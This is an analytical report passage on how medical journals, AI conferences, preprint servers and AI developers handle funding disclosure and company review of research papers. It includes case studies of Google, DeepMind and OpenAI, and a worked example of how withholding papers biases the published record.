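A disclosure rule affects only submitted papers, so ICMJE relies on registration to reveal studies that are never submitted. Since 2005, its journals have required researchers to enter a clinical trial in a public registry, with 24 items of information about it, before the first patient joins. Registering after the trial, when the researchers already know the result, does not count. ICMJE says the purpose is to prevent selective publication and reporting. A company can still decide not to publish, but anyone can see that the trial took place and ask what happened to it.

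In 2007, the United States passed a law requiring researchers to register trials and deposit the results in a public database. This goes further than a journal can, because it applies to trials that nobody writes up.

Since July 2018, reports of clinical trials in ICMJE journals have also had to include a data sharing statement. Authors must state whether they will share data on individual participants and, if so, which data, when, with whom and for what kinds of analysis. They can answer "no" but not "undecided". The rule still allows sponsors to restrict the data, but it makes those restrictions visible to readers.

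ICMJE defines a clinical trial as any project that assigns people to a health-related intervention to study its effect on their health. It encourages but doesn't require registration of other kinds of research. An experiment that gave patients a therapy chatbot would probably have to be registered, but a test of whether the chatbot will explain how to make a weapon would not. A developer could publish only those tests that had flattering results without breaking any ICMJE rule.

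### Rules from industry, medicine and philosophy

Drug companies have their own guideline for the research they sponsor, Good Publication Practice, which allows the sponsor to review the manuscript within limits. According to Springer Healthcare Plus's *Before Starting*, a publisher's summary of the guideline, the sponsor and authors should sign an agreement before work on a publication begins. The agreement should disclose the sponsor's role in reviewing the text, for example for medical accuracy, intellectual property or legal reasons, and set a reasonable time for the review. The recommended maximum is 30 days, the lower end of the range the editors suggested in 2001.

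Under the guideline, employees with commercial roles should not review or approve a manuscript. This is a sensible way to manage a conflict of interest, since a company's scientists may have useful corrections, while its sales staff are mainly interested in how the product comes across. The authors have the final say on where to publish and are responsible for the final text. They and the sponsor should settle any disagreement about the findings through honest scientific debate. But the guideline also refers to a "review and approval process through the sponsor", and it doesn't make clear enough what happens if the sponsor still objects when the 30 days run out.

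Good Publication Practice also sets deadlines for publishing. For a product already on the market, authors should submit results within 18 months of the trial's end. For a product still in development, the limit is 12 months after approval, or 18 months after the company stops developing it. Boots would have missed such a deadline by years. Unlike a limit on review time, a deadline also covers a company that never lets anyone start writing.

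The guideline requires less data sharing than ICMJE's new section. It requires sponsors to give authors the relevant aggregated data (totals and averages), along with documents such as the protocol and validated tables if the authors need them to judge the findings. An academic who received only these would not have had access to the primary data. The guideline also covers what authors should disclose to readers about their funding and relationships, but the sponsor's role in review goes in the agreement, which readers don't see.

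*Guidelines for Researchers Involved in Manufacturer-Sponsored Trials*, from the American Academy of Emergency Medicine, includes a model disclosure for authors whose contract protected their right to publish. In it, authors state that they could publish the results even if doing so might hurt the manufacturer's market value, and that they did not send the manuscript to the manufacturer for review or approval before publication. The academy recommends that editors give such papers priority over similar ones in which funding bias remains possible.

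Rewarding authors for a clean contract, rather than punishing them for a bad one, gives them a reason to volunteer the information. Over time, readers might also begin to wonder about papers without such a statement. But the model wording is stricter than the problem requires. A manufacturer may spot a real error in a draft, yet a team that showed it the manuscript could not use this statement, even if the manufacturer had no power to change or delay the text.

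The journal *Philosophy of Science* requires authors to disclose all "restricted research funding" from the past 36 months, whether or not it supported the paper, according to Cambridge University Press's *Publishing ethics* page for the journal. The journal defines this as funding whose source restricts how the money may be used, so the term doesn't refer to restrictions on publication.

For example, a philosopher might have a grant that she can spend only on research into machine consciousness, from a foundation that will never ask to see a draft. That is restricted funding, and she has to disclose it even in a paper about quantum mechanics. Another philosopher might receive a gift from a company to spend however he likes, after promising to show the company anything he writes about its products. Under the journal's definition, that gift is unrestricted, so he would have to disclose it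 only under a broader part of the rule, which covers unrestricted funds and financial, professional, contractual or personal ties that people could reasonably see as relevant to the paper or as an undue influence on it.

The rule is still useful because a funder that earmarks its money has chosen a topic, so several years of earmarked grants can give readers a fair idea of what an author has been paid to think about. The journal publishes the information with the article and shows it to editors during review, but keeps it from anonymous reviewers. Reviewers therefore judge the argument without knowing who paid the author, and the disclosure doesn't give away the author's identity.

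### How much control the rules still allow

Matheson (2016), in *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing*, argues that a paper can follow the ICMJE recommendations even when a company starts the study, owns and analyses the data, plans the paper and has it drafted, while academics appear as its main authors. He compared the recommendations, section by section, with what he knew of drug companies' practices from working with them. Nearly 2,000 journals had adopted the recommendations by then. He credits them with raising standards, especially by requiring trial registration, and thinks medical literature would be much worse without them.

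His first complaint was that the recommendations let companies own and analyse the data, and did not require an independent analysis or require academic authors to have looked at the full dataset. He wrote that many academic authors see only the company's summary of the results. He thought the advice to avoid restrictive contracts was too weak, and wanted ICMJE to insist on contracts that give senior academic authors full and lasting use of the anonymised patient data, with the right to analyse it however they like.

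The 2026 changes partly address this. One academic author should now have seen the primary data, and research agreements should guarantee access. But the new section doesn't cover who owns the data, and it still doesn't require anyone outside the company to run the analysis.

Matheson is just as worried about the writing. Companies often pay professional writers to draft papers. Under ICMJE's rules, someone who only helps with the writing is not an author, and named authors need not have written any of the paper if they revised it critically and meet the other conditions. He traces the policy to a 1995 exchange in *JAMA*. DeBakey and DeBakey argued that hired writers have no place in writing a medical paper, because the work involves analysing and interpreting evidence. The *JAMA* editors Flanagin and Rennie replied that many scientists need such help and that journals should require its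 disclosure instead of banning it. Two years later Rennie condemned Boots for suppressing Dong's paper, so he evidently saw a large difference between helping authors write and preventing them from publishing.

Matheson sides with the critics. A skilled writer with a client in mind can choose which result opens the abstract and how much space a side effect gets, even if the contract doesn't mention this. Readers of the role-of-sponsor statement would learn that the company paid for writing assistance, which sounds harmless. It is hard to know how often papers are slanted this way, and Matheson doesn't try to measure it. His evidence is a close reading of the rules and his own experience of the trade.

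He also objects to the vocabulary of the version he examined, which doesn't use words such as "company" and "marketing" but refers to "sponsors" that provide "support". These terms suggest that the study belongs to the academics and the company merely helped, when the company may have conceived the study and could have hired different academics to front it. Authors don't have to report who had the idea for the study, who owns the database or which product the paper helps to sell. The recommendations also give no guidance on company employees as co-authors, who may pass on comments from colleagues who are never named.

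Matheson suggests naming the company in the title, in a label above the text or as lead author, so that readers know from the start that the work is commercial. He also says that good industry science belongs in journals.

AI developers already do some of this. A system card carries the developer's name, so readers can tell it isn't a university study. A paper that a developer writes with academics is closer to what worries him, particularly if the academics are listed first and only the developer has seen the logs.

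## What AI conferences, preprint servers and company reports require

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and each conference writes its own rules. In *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) say a conference can ban papers whose authors have certain financial interests, require disclosure at submission, require it in the final paper, or let authors decide whether to disclose. They recommend only that each conference choose an approach and explain it clearly. Between them, the big AI conferences now use every option except the ban.

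### The NeurIPS funding statement

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has the most detailed current rule. Its main track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) requires the final version of an accepted paper to include a funding statement and competing interests disclosures. Authors answer two questions, which also appear in NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement*.

The first question is whether any author received third-party funding or support for the work in the 36 months before submission. Support includes staff, data collection and labelling, computing hardware, cloud computing and programming help. The sample answer lists a government grant, donated GPUs (chips used to train and run AI models) and a scholarship from a company.

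Including hardware and cloud services in the question is useful because an AI safety team may need computing power more than cash. A team that paid its own salaries but ran its experiments on a developer's free cloud credits would have to name the developer. The question doesn't mention free or early access to a model, but the phrase "any aspect of the submitted work" seems broad enough to include it.

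The second question covers financial relationships outside the paper over the same 36 months. Authors should list any organisation broadly relevant to the work, however small the payment. Examples include part-time jobs, sabbaticals at companies, lecture fees, advisory board fees and travel costs. Unlike the ICMJE form, the question explicitly includes employment, so it would cover a job the author has since left.

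In other respects, NeurIPS asks for less than ICMJE. The 36-month limit applies even to money for the paper itself, so researchers on a five-year project could leave out the grant that started it. The second question covers only financial ties, so authors needn't disclose an unpaid seat on a campaign group's board. Owning shares is clearly a financial relationship, but shares aren't among the examples. NeurIPS asks authors to list "revenue paid or promised to be paid", and someone with stock in a private company may never have received any.

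Authors also don't have to declare an organisation listed as their primary affiliation, which is reasonable on its own because the byline already names it. But suppose a developer's employees test its newest model and report that it is safe. Their salaries and computing came from their employer, so they could answer "none" to both questions: they have no third party to name under the first, and the second exempts the employer. Readers would know where the authors work but not whether they own shares in the company.

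Neither question covers the sponsor's power over the paper. ICMJE asks that articles report any restrictions on submitting them for publication, but NeurIPS has no equivalent requirement. If a company gave a university team cloud credits on condition that it could hold the paper back for 60 days, NeurIPS would require the team to report the credits but not the condition.

Authors add the statement only after NeurIPS has accepted the paper, because reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote it and a grant number could reveal that. As a result, reviewers might assess a paper praising a company's safety filter without knowing that the company paid for the research. Cranor and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that some conferences may decide to give up anonymity in such cases. The rule also doesn't cover rejected papers, because it applies only to final versions and they never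 have one. Their authors can still choose to make them public on OpenReview, the website that handles the reviews.

### Conflicts between authors and reviewers

Conflict-of-interest rules at AI conferences usually cover conflicts between a paper's authors and its reviewers. Authors and reviewers at NeurIPS list their affiliations from the past three years on their OpenReview profiles, including consulting that takes up only 20% of their time. They also list relatives, close personal relationships, thesis advisers and recent co-authors. The system then keeps papers away from reviewers who share an institution with an author. ICML uses almost the same system.

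These rules stop people from reviewing their friends' papers, but they don't show readers whether an author has a stake in the result. They may also miss financial ties between a reviewer and an author's employer, because a research grant is not an affiliation. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many conference papers, has a broader policy on such ties. ACM counts a relationship between a funder and a grant recipient as a conflict if it existed within the past two years or is likely to begin within the next year. It also counts potential financial gain and personal or professional rivalry.

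The career section of an OpenReview profile is public, so a reader could look up every author of a paper and might find a consulting job that the paper doesn't mention. But people update their profiles, so a reader who looks years later may not see what was there when the paper came out. NeurIPS warns authors that an out-of-date profile can get their paper rejected without review, but the handbook's section on the funding statement doesn't specify a penalty for leaving something out.

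### What other AI conferences ask

ICML requires authors to disclose conflicts of interest when they submit a paper. Its *Peer-review Ethics* covers any financial or other substantive conflict that people could reasonably think influenced the work, and gives the example of company funding for a paper that evaluates the company's own product. The program chairs, who run the selection of papers, and the conference's integrity chair see the disclosure. Reviewers don't, unless the program chairs decide that a detail matters and can share it without revealing who the authors are.

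The final version of an ICML paper must include "a brief statement summarizing relevant conflicts and sources of financial support". ICML doesn't give authors a list of questions or a time period, so the contents will depend on what each author thinks is relevant. "Other substantive conflicts" could include a sponsor's veto or a non-disparagement agreement, but authors would have to think of that themselves. The 2025 rules, ICML's *Publication Ethics*, asked for "all sources of financial support", and the new version drops "all". Authors could also overlook the requirement, because the section on final versions in the ICML author instructions doesn't mention it.

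ICLR, another large machine learning conference, leaves disclosure to authors' judgment. For 2027, it encourages authors to add an ethics statement if they feel their paper raises ethical questions, and suggests "potential conflicts of interest and sponsorship" as one topic.

FAccT, an ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, seems to have relaxed its disclosure rules. In 2023 it required a detailed funding disclosure in final papers, according to Cranor and colleagues. Its form covered 36 months of grants, contracts, employment, royalties and patents, and told authors to list anything they were unsure about. The guide for the 2027 conference says only that authors "may include" a competing interests section (FAccT, 2026).

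The same guide requires every author to say whether they used generative AI in writing the paper, and FAccT can reject a paper without review if they don't. An author must therefore disclose using a chatbot to fix grammar, but can choose whether to disclose consulting work for the company that makes it. ICLR 2027 also requires a section on AI use, which suggests that conferences can introduce disclosure rules quickly when they are worried about an issue.

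FAccT papers also come under ACM's policies. Under ACM's policy on research with human participants, authors should declare potential conflicts so that reviewers and editors can decide whether they are significant. The declaration is mainly for them, and readers may never see it.

Some other computing conferences have firmer rules. Cranor and colleagues report that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy asks authors to go beyond "the standard funding lines" and disclose any financial interest related to the research. Its examples include a seat on a foundation's technical advisory board. The European machine learning conference ECML PKDD requires authors to report any circumstances that might undermine their independence, including their funding. It also tells researchers to comply with agreements about publication. ICMJE tells authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their freedom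 to publish, so a researcher whose sponsor can veto publication would get quite different advice from the two codes.

### Preprints, forums and company reports

Many AI papers first appear on arXiv, a free preprint server that doesn't seem to require a statement about funding, competing interests or publication constraints. Cranor and colleagues say that preprint archives lack the oversight that publishers and conferences provide, and call the use of these archives "a 'work in progress'" in terms of responsible research.

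Conference disclosure rules have the same weakness. NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint under their names before or during review, but its funding rule covers only the final version. The rule can take effect long after people first read the work, as with *Nature*'s rules and the insecure-code paper.

Authors can still disclose voluntarily. The January 2026 preprint *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* has an unusually thorough disclosure statement. One author was senior personnel on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received no money from it. Google and Meta paid for accommodation at conferences that two of the authors attended, and Microsoft gave money and cloud credits to their research centre. The authors state that they have no other funding, collaboration or employment ties to any company that owns a social media platform. This is much more informative than "no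 competing interests", because readers can see which ties the authors considered.

The forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum don't appear to have a standard disclosure either. Some people post under pseudonyms, so readers may not know where the author works.

When a developer publishes a system card or a post on its own website, the developer obviously paid for it. Readers don't know, for example, whether the people who ran the tests own shares in the company, who approved the text, or whether the company left out any results. A journal editor or program chair could ask, but a company that publishes its own report doesn't have to go through either.

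The table compares what each venue asks authors to tell readers.

| | ICMJE | NeurIPS | ICML | arXiv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who paid | All support for the paper, with no time limit | Third-party support in the past 36 months, including hardware and cloud computing | Brief summary of financial support | No apparent requirement |
| Employment and shares | Shares named; no line for employment | Employment named, except the primary affiliation; shares not named | Relevant conflicts, with no list of types | No apparent requirement |
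| Who could change or stop publication | Sponsor's role and any restrictions on submission | Not asked | Not asked directly | No apparent requirement |
| What authors may not say in public | Not asked directly | Not asked | Not asked directly | No apparent requirement |

### How common industry ties are

The best-known count of industry ties in computer science dates from 2020. For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the web pages and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could establish whether a professor had received research funding or awards from these companies in 149 cases, and the answer was yes in 77 of them (52%).

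They also looked at the 49 professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness since 2015, this time counting any financial tie, including a graduate fellowship or an old internship. Of the 33 professors whose history they could establish, 32 had such a tie. The 97% figure comes from this group and leaves out the 16 professors for whom they lacked information. The 32 professors with a known tie make up 65% of all 49.

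Both figures cover a whole career, so they include many ties that no conference would require authors to disclose today. A professor who did an internship at Microsoft in 2004 counts the same as one with a current Google grant. The four universities are among the richest and best connected, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from them. Their sample covers ethics and fairness, which overlaps with AI safety, but they collected it before Anthropic existed.

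The conferences also have financial ties to technology companies that an author's disclosure statement wouldn't cover. Abdalla and Abdalla found that NeurIPS had at least two large technology companies among its top-level sponsors every year from 2015, and that FAccT had taken money from at least one in each of its first three years.

In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) classified authors' affiliations by type in 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. About 28% of the papers had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. Only 2.7% came entirely from companies. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main conferences, did not require a conflict of interest statement. Bosten and Kleinberg suggested that it add a simple checkbox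 or statement at submission.

The study counts any paper with a company author as having a conflict of interest. Readers can already see these ties in the byline. Because the method relies on bylines, it can't measure how many university authors have undisclosed consulting fees or grants. The study is probably more directly relevant to AI safety than the count of professors, since many studies of how language models behave appear at these conferences.

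*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* looked for undisclosed industry ties in 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The researchers searched public records for ties between the papers' 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They checked every funding and employment tie by hand, and counted only those within the three to five years that the journal's own policy covered. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% revealed an industry link anywhere in the text, including the byline. Disclosure had not clearly improved over time.

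Of the 80 academic editors who handled the papers, 34% also had a tie to one of the companies, as did about 30% of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named. The published papers didn't mention any of these ties. For editors with ties, 11% of the papers they handled were by their own recent co-authors. The study found no case of an editor without industry ties handling a recent co-author's paper.

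The true figures are probably higher. When the researchers compared public records with the editors' own CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The researchers also had no way to find most consulting work, shares or unrestricted gifts.

Outside researchers in both social media and AI safety need companies to give them data or access. But the most common tie in the study was collaboration with a company's employees, which is so ordinary in AI safety that many researchers wouldn't think of it as an interest to disclose. The two NeurIPS questions cover only money, so an unpaid collaboration wouldn't count. The 49% therefore isn't a good estimate for AI safety. The study is more useful as a warning about enforcement, since many authors didn't follow their journals' disclosure policies.

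There doesn't seem to be a published audit of how many NeurIPS papers include a funding statement or how complete those statements are. Older evidence from the conference suggests that asking authors a specific question can increase disclosure. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) looked at NeurIPS papers that had used crowdsourced workers. In 2020, 4 of 34 papers (12%) reported what the workers were paid. The next year, a new checklist included a question about pay, and 26 of 48 papers (54%) did so. The checklist also included a question about ethics board review, but the share of papers that discussed it rose only from 18% to 19%.

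Auditing funding statements would be fairly easy. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) used a language model to find statements about AI use in 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 3,216 accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference. On a test set of 100 papers, the model's results matched those of human readers perfectly. The same method could count how many NeurIPS papers have a funding statement and how many authors declare nothing. Checking whether those authors had anything to declare would require an equivalent of Open Payments for AI companies.

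## Researchers employed by developers and company review of their papers

A researcher who works for an AI developer usually needs the company's permission to publish. Company reviewers read the draft first and may ask for changes that readers never hear about. Much of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from leaked emails and interviews with staff. The most detailed account is of Google in 2020.

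### How a paper leaves a company

Google required its researchers to hand in a paper for internal review two weeks before they submitted it anywhere else. A "cross functional team" from several parts of the company then read it and could ask for changes or decide it was unsuitable. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, described this procedure in an email to staff, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

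Google's standard review of papers looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. In 2020 the company added another round for "sensitive topics", according to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). For some topics, such as face analysis, it asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before they started. The dozens of sensitive topics included bias in Google's services, location data, self-driving vehicles, China, the oil industry and systems that recommend content.

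Senior scientists who review a paper may say that it ignores relevant work. Lawyers may object to a sentence that seems to admit the company broke the law. Communications staff tend to care about tone and whether the paper names a product, and security staff may want to remove anything that would help an attacker. Miles Brundage, who had been OpenAI's head of policy research, wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* (2024) that so many people reviewed the company's output, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and still thought it reasonable for companies to have some.

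Most people would accept that a paper can leave out information to protect users' privacy, avoid spreading dangerous details or keep trade secrets. Privacy is the simplest of these reasons. If a researcher gets a chatbot to output someone's phone number from its training data, the paper can report this without printing the number.

Delaying publication can be justified when the details are dangerous. Under OpenAI's written policy for security flaws it finds in other people's software, a security engineer checks each report before it goes out, and OpenAI usually makes a flaw public only after the software's owner explicitly agrees. This gives the owner time to fix the flaw and also something close to a veto, although the policy has exceptions.

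Trade secrets cause more trouble because the secret can itself be the safety problem. In 2026 Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, whose staff it was letting into its offices and systems, but to leave out "model architectures", the internal designs of its models. It said these had a high risk of leaking, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn say they had warned the company about possible new architectures that could make AI systems harder to understand or control. If they were right, a paper explaining the danger would have had to discuss what a company most wants to keep secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both cited trade secrets while seeking control over what outside evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for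 independent reviews* (2026).

### Google's review in 2020

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she wrote a paper with four Google colleagues and several outsiders about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. The paper covered the models' racial bias and environmental impact. Google was already using one of these models in its search engine (Fortune, 2020).

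The paper entered internal review on 7 October and received approval the next day, according to Vice. In November a senior manager told Gebru to retract it by the 27th. She wrote to colleagues that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates. Her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but nobody would tell her who had written them. She replied in detail, and says the company ignored her reply and repeated the order.

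Dean, however, said the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers, and that it ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone Dean had consulted. Google said it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her. She had asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and the company cut off her email before she got back, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

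The missed review deadline explains little about how Google treated the paper. A group of Google employees who supported Gebru published figures from the internal review system, and Vice reported them. Most reviews took place just before the deadline, and 41% after it. The figures come from campaigners, but if they are right, Google held this paper to a rule that it often let other authors break.

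Dean later told staff that it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures, and Gebru defended the citation. A conference reviewer could have raised the same scientific objection, and the authors could have corrected the paper or argued back. Conference reviewers are usually anonymous too, so Google's refusal to name its reviewers was not unusual in itself. But conference reviewers don't normally work for a company that uses the technology under criticism, and they can't stop the authors from submitting the paper elsewhere.

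Reuters couldn't establish whether Gebru's paper went through the sensitive topics review, but it found three other papers that Google's reviewers had softened:

- A senior manager told the authors of a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though without hiding "the real challenges". The draft had mentioned YouTube, which Google owns, and concerns about disinformation and political polarisation. The published version had no references to Google products and said that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness.
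- A paper on understanding a foreign language originally referred to mistakes by Google Translate. The published version says that the authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they fixed inaccurate translations.
- A third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. It took more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers to get it out.

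Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the third paper, described the lawyers' edits in an email to hundreds of colleagues, which Reuters obtained. *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reports that the lawyers had him change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They also made the researchers delete references to Google technology and the finding that the model had leaked copyrighted content.

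Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said they had edited the paper thoroughly because they found some legal terms used inaccurately. This is a fair explanation for removing "breach", which has a legal meaning. But it is hard to see what was legally inaccurate about "concerns", and deleting a finding goes well beyond correcting terms.

Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. The three papers that reporters heard about would be about 1.5% of that total. This share may understate how often company review affected papers, because reporters may have missed other cases and a researcher who expects trouble may soften a draft before any reviewer sees it.

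Google promised changes in February 2021. Dean admitted to staff that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. The company was also testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and said most papers would not need extra vetting.

### Google DeepMind's rules in 2025

By 2025 the reported reasons for holding papers back were mostly about competition. Seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the *Financial Times* that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish. They said the aim was to protect the company's lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

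*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers now needed several approvals and that certain papers had to wait six months. That is at least three times the 30 to 60 days that the medical editors suggested in 2001. The company blocked other papers entirely. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main AI model, and comparisons in which Gemini did badly.

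A six-month delay makes commercial sense for a paper on a better way to train models, because competitors could copy the method immediately and readers lose little by learning of it later. Blocking an unfavourable comparison is much harder to defend. Competitors can't build anything from the news that Gemini scored poorly, and withholding it mainly protects Gemini's reputation.

DeepMind also held back research that showed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. This seems odd for a competitor. One possible reason is the principle in OpenAI's own policy that the owner of a flawed system should have time to fix it. Whatever the reason, readers end up with too favourable a view of AI models in general, as they do when DeepMind holds back bad news about Gemini. That matters more for safety than which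 company benefits.

These reports are all based on one newspaper article and on scientists who mostly spoke anonymously. They don't give the number of papers DeepMind delayed or blocked.

### OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025. In a farewell message he wrote that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". *WIRED* reported this from unnamed sources, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises its story. At least one other member of the team had left. Some of *WIRED*'s sources thought that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses, and that it preferred good news, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

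Until a year earlier, the economics team had belonged to Brundage's group, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very capable AI. When Brundage left, OpenAI moved the team under its new chief economist. A chief economist is an obvious person to run an economics team, so the move doesn't show that anyone meant to control the team's findings.

OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring the chief economist. After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a reply to staff that his view on hard subjects was "not that we shouldn't talk about them", but that OpenAI had put AI into the world and so had to take responsibility for what followed. He may have meant that OpenAI should help fix the problems its economists find. A researcher could also take him to mean that findings should wait until the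 company has an answer to them, which might take years.

OpenAI's reply doesn't refute the accusation, because a team can publish more papers overall while unfavourable ones go unpublished. But the evidence for the accusation is also thin, since neither Cunningham, in his reported message, nor Brundage, in his post, named a paper that OpenAI blocked. Brundage is the better source, because he wrote under his own name and had helped write the rules. His complaint was fairly mild, and he also gave other reasons for leaving, including a wish to be less biased.

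Cunningham now works on AI capabilities and evaluation methods at METR, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, his staff page.

### What selective release does to the evidence

Suppose a developer's researchers run 20 sound studies of its models, ten with favourable results and ten with unfavourable ones. If company review stops six of the unfavourable studies, readers see ten favourable papers and four unfavourable ones. The published record is then 71% favourable (10 out of 14), compared with 50% of all the studies. An outside team would not discover this by repeating the 14 published studies, because it would get the same results.

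Stopping six papers doesn't always mislead readers. It depends on which six:

| Papers that review stops | Favourable papers published | Unfavourable papers published | Favourable share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 7 | 7 | 50% |
| 6 unfavourable | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| 6 favourable | 4 | 10 | 29% |

The company could truthfully print "reviewed by the company" on every paper in all four cases, so the label wouldn't help a reader tell the cases apart.

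A count of withheld papers is much more useful. Suppose a reader knows that a company published ten favourable papers and four unfavourable ones, and withheld six. Favourable results make up 71% of the published papers, but their share of all 20 could be anywhere from 50%, if all six withheld papers were unfavourable, to 80%, if all six were favourable. The reader can therefore see that 71% could be far too high.

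If a company publishes *f* favourable and *u* unfavourable papers and withholds *w*, the true share of favourable papers is between *f* / (*f* + *u* + *w*) and (*f* + *w*) / (*f* + *u* + *w*). The width of that range is the fraction of papers withheld. A company that withholds one paper in 20 leaves a range of 5 percentage points, and one that withholds six in 20 leaves a range of 30. Readers can't work out the range unless they know how many papers were withheld.

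The count would include all three papers that Google softened as published, so a company should also report whether reviewers changed the findings or the wording. The count would also omit any study that a researcher dropped after talking to the legal team, because there would be no paper to withhold. To include those studies, the company would need to log each study at the start, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

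Delays are another gap. If the company delays the six unfavourable papers by six months rather than blocking them, the published record is 71% favourable until they come out and 50% afterwards. By then the company may have replaced the model they describe, and a government may have made a decision about it.

Outsiders have tried to work out what companies leave unpublished by looking at what they publish. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About half were about improving human feedback in training (31 papers) or making models more robust against unusual inputs (10). Only one was about building a misbehaving model in order to study it, and none was about risks from several AI systems interacting. Counting published papers can't show whether the companies did such research and kept it internal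 or didn't do it.

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic reasons to avoid researching or publicising findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. In their sample, only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes areas of real-world use, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. Most university papers don't need a developer's approval, so company review probably isn't the main reason these topics get so little attention. Strauss and colleagues also point out that outsiders have very little data on how people use AI products, which would hold back university researchers even if nobody blocked a paper.

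### Is an affiliation enough?

A developer could reasonably argue that its researchers' papers don't need a separate statement about funding or company review, because readers who see "OpenAI" in a byline know who paid for the research and can guess that someone at the company approved it.

Sometimes a paper's byline doesn't show the company's connection to it. The published version of the recommendation paper didn't credit Google's researchers, and Reuters couldn't find out why. A version of Gebru's paper that appeared online in January 2021 listed no Google affiliation. It named "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author, a pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, who co-led the ethics team with Gebru and said the company had ordered her name removed from the paper.

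Even when the byline names the company, it doesn't show how much money an author has at stake. Two employees on the same paper might list the same affiliation, though one is new and has only a salary, which will be the same whatever the paper finds, while the other is a longtime employee with $5 million in company shares. If bad test results delayed a model and cut the share price by 4%, the second author would lose $200,000.

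Pay packages for the most sought-after AI researchers reach hundreds of millions of dollars, according to an Axios report relayed by 72news's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026). The report covers pay in general and gives no figure for shares. Axios also reports that scarcity gives these researchers enormous leverage over their employers. A famous scientist with a huge stake may therefore find it easier to resist a lawyer's edits than a junior colleague with almost none, so the size of a shareholding isn't a reliable measure of bias. Readers would still want to know it, and papers could easily disclose it in broad bands, such as under $100,000 or over $1 million.

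The best argument for leaving things as they are is that readers already discount company papers, as many surely do. Brundage wrote that people are right to question industry's policy ideas because of its financial conflicts of interest.

But readers have to guess how much to discount a developer's papers. Suppose two developers have each published ten favourable papers and four unfavourable ones, but the first has withheld nothing and the second has withheld six unfavourable papers. Readers who see only the affiliations will discount both developers' papers equally, so they will trust the second too much or the first too little. The first developer therefore has more to gain from reporting how many papers it has published and withheld.

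Discounting everything company researchers say equally can also hide real warnings. Brundage believed AI was improving very fast and policymakers needed to act sooner, but found that people often dismissed this as hype when it came from someone in the industry. One of his hopes in leaving OpenAI was that they would take it more seriously from an outsider. VentureBeat (2020) reported that after Gebru's departure, some computer scientists began refusing to review any Google AI research until the company changed its position. Their refusal hurt every researcher at Google, including those who had protested on her behalf.

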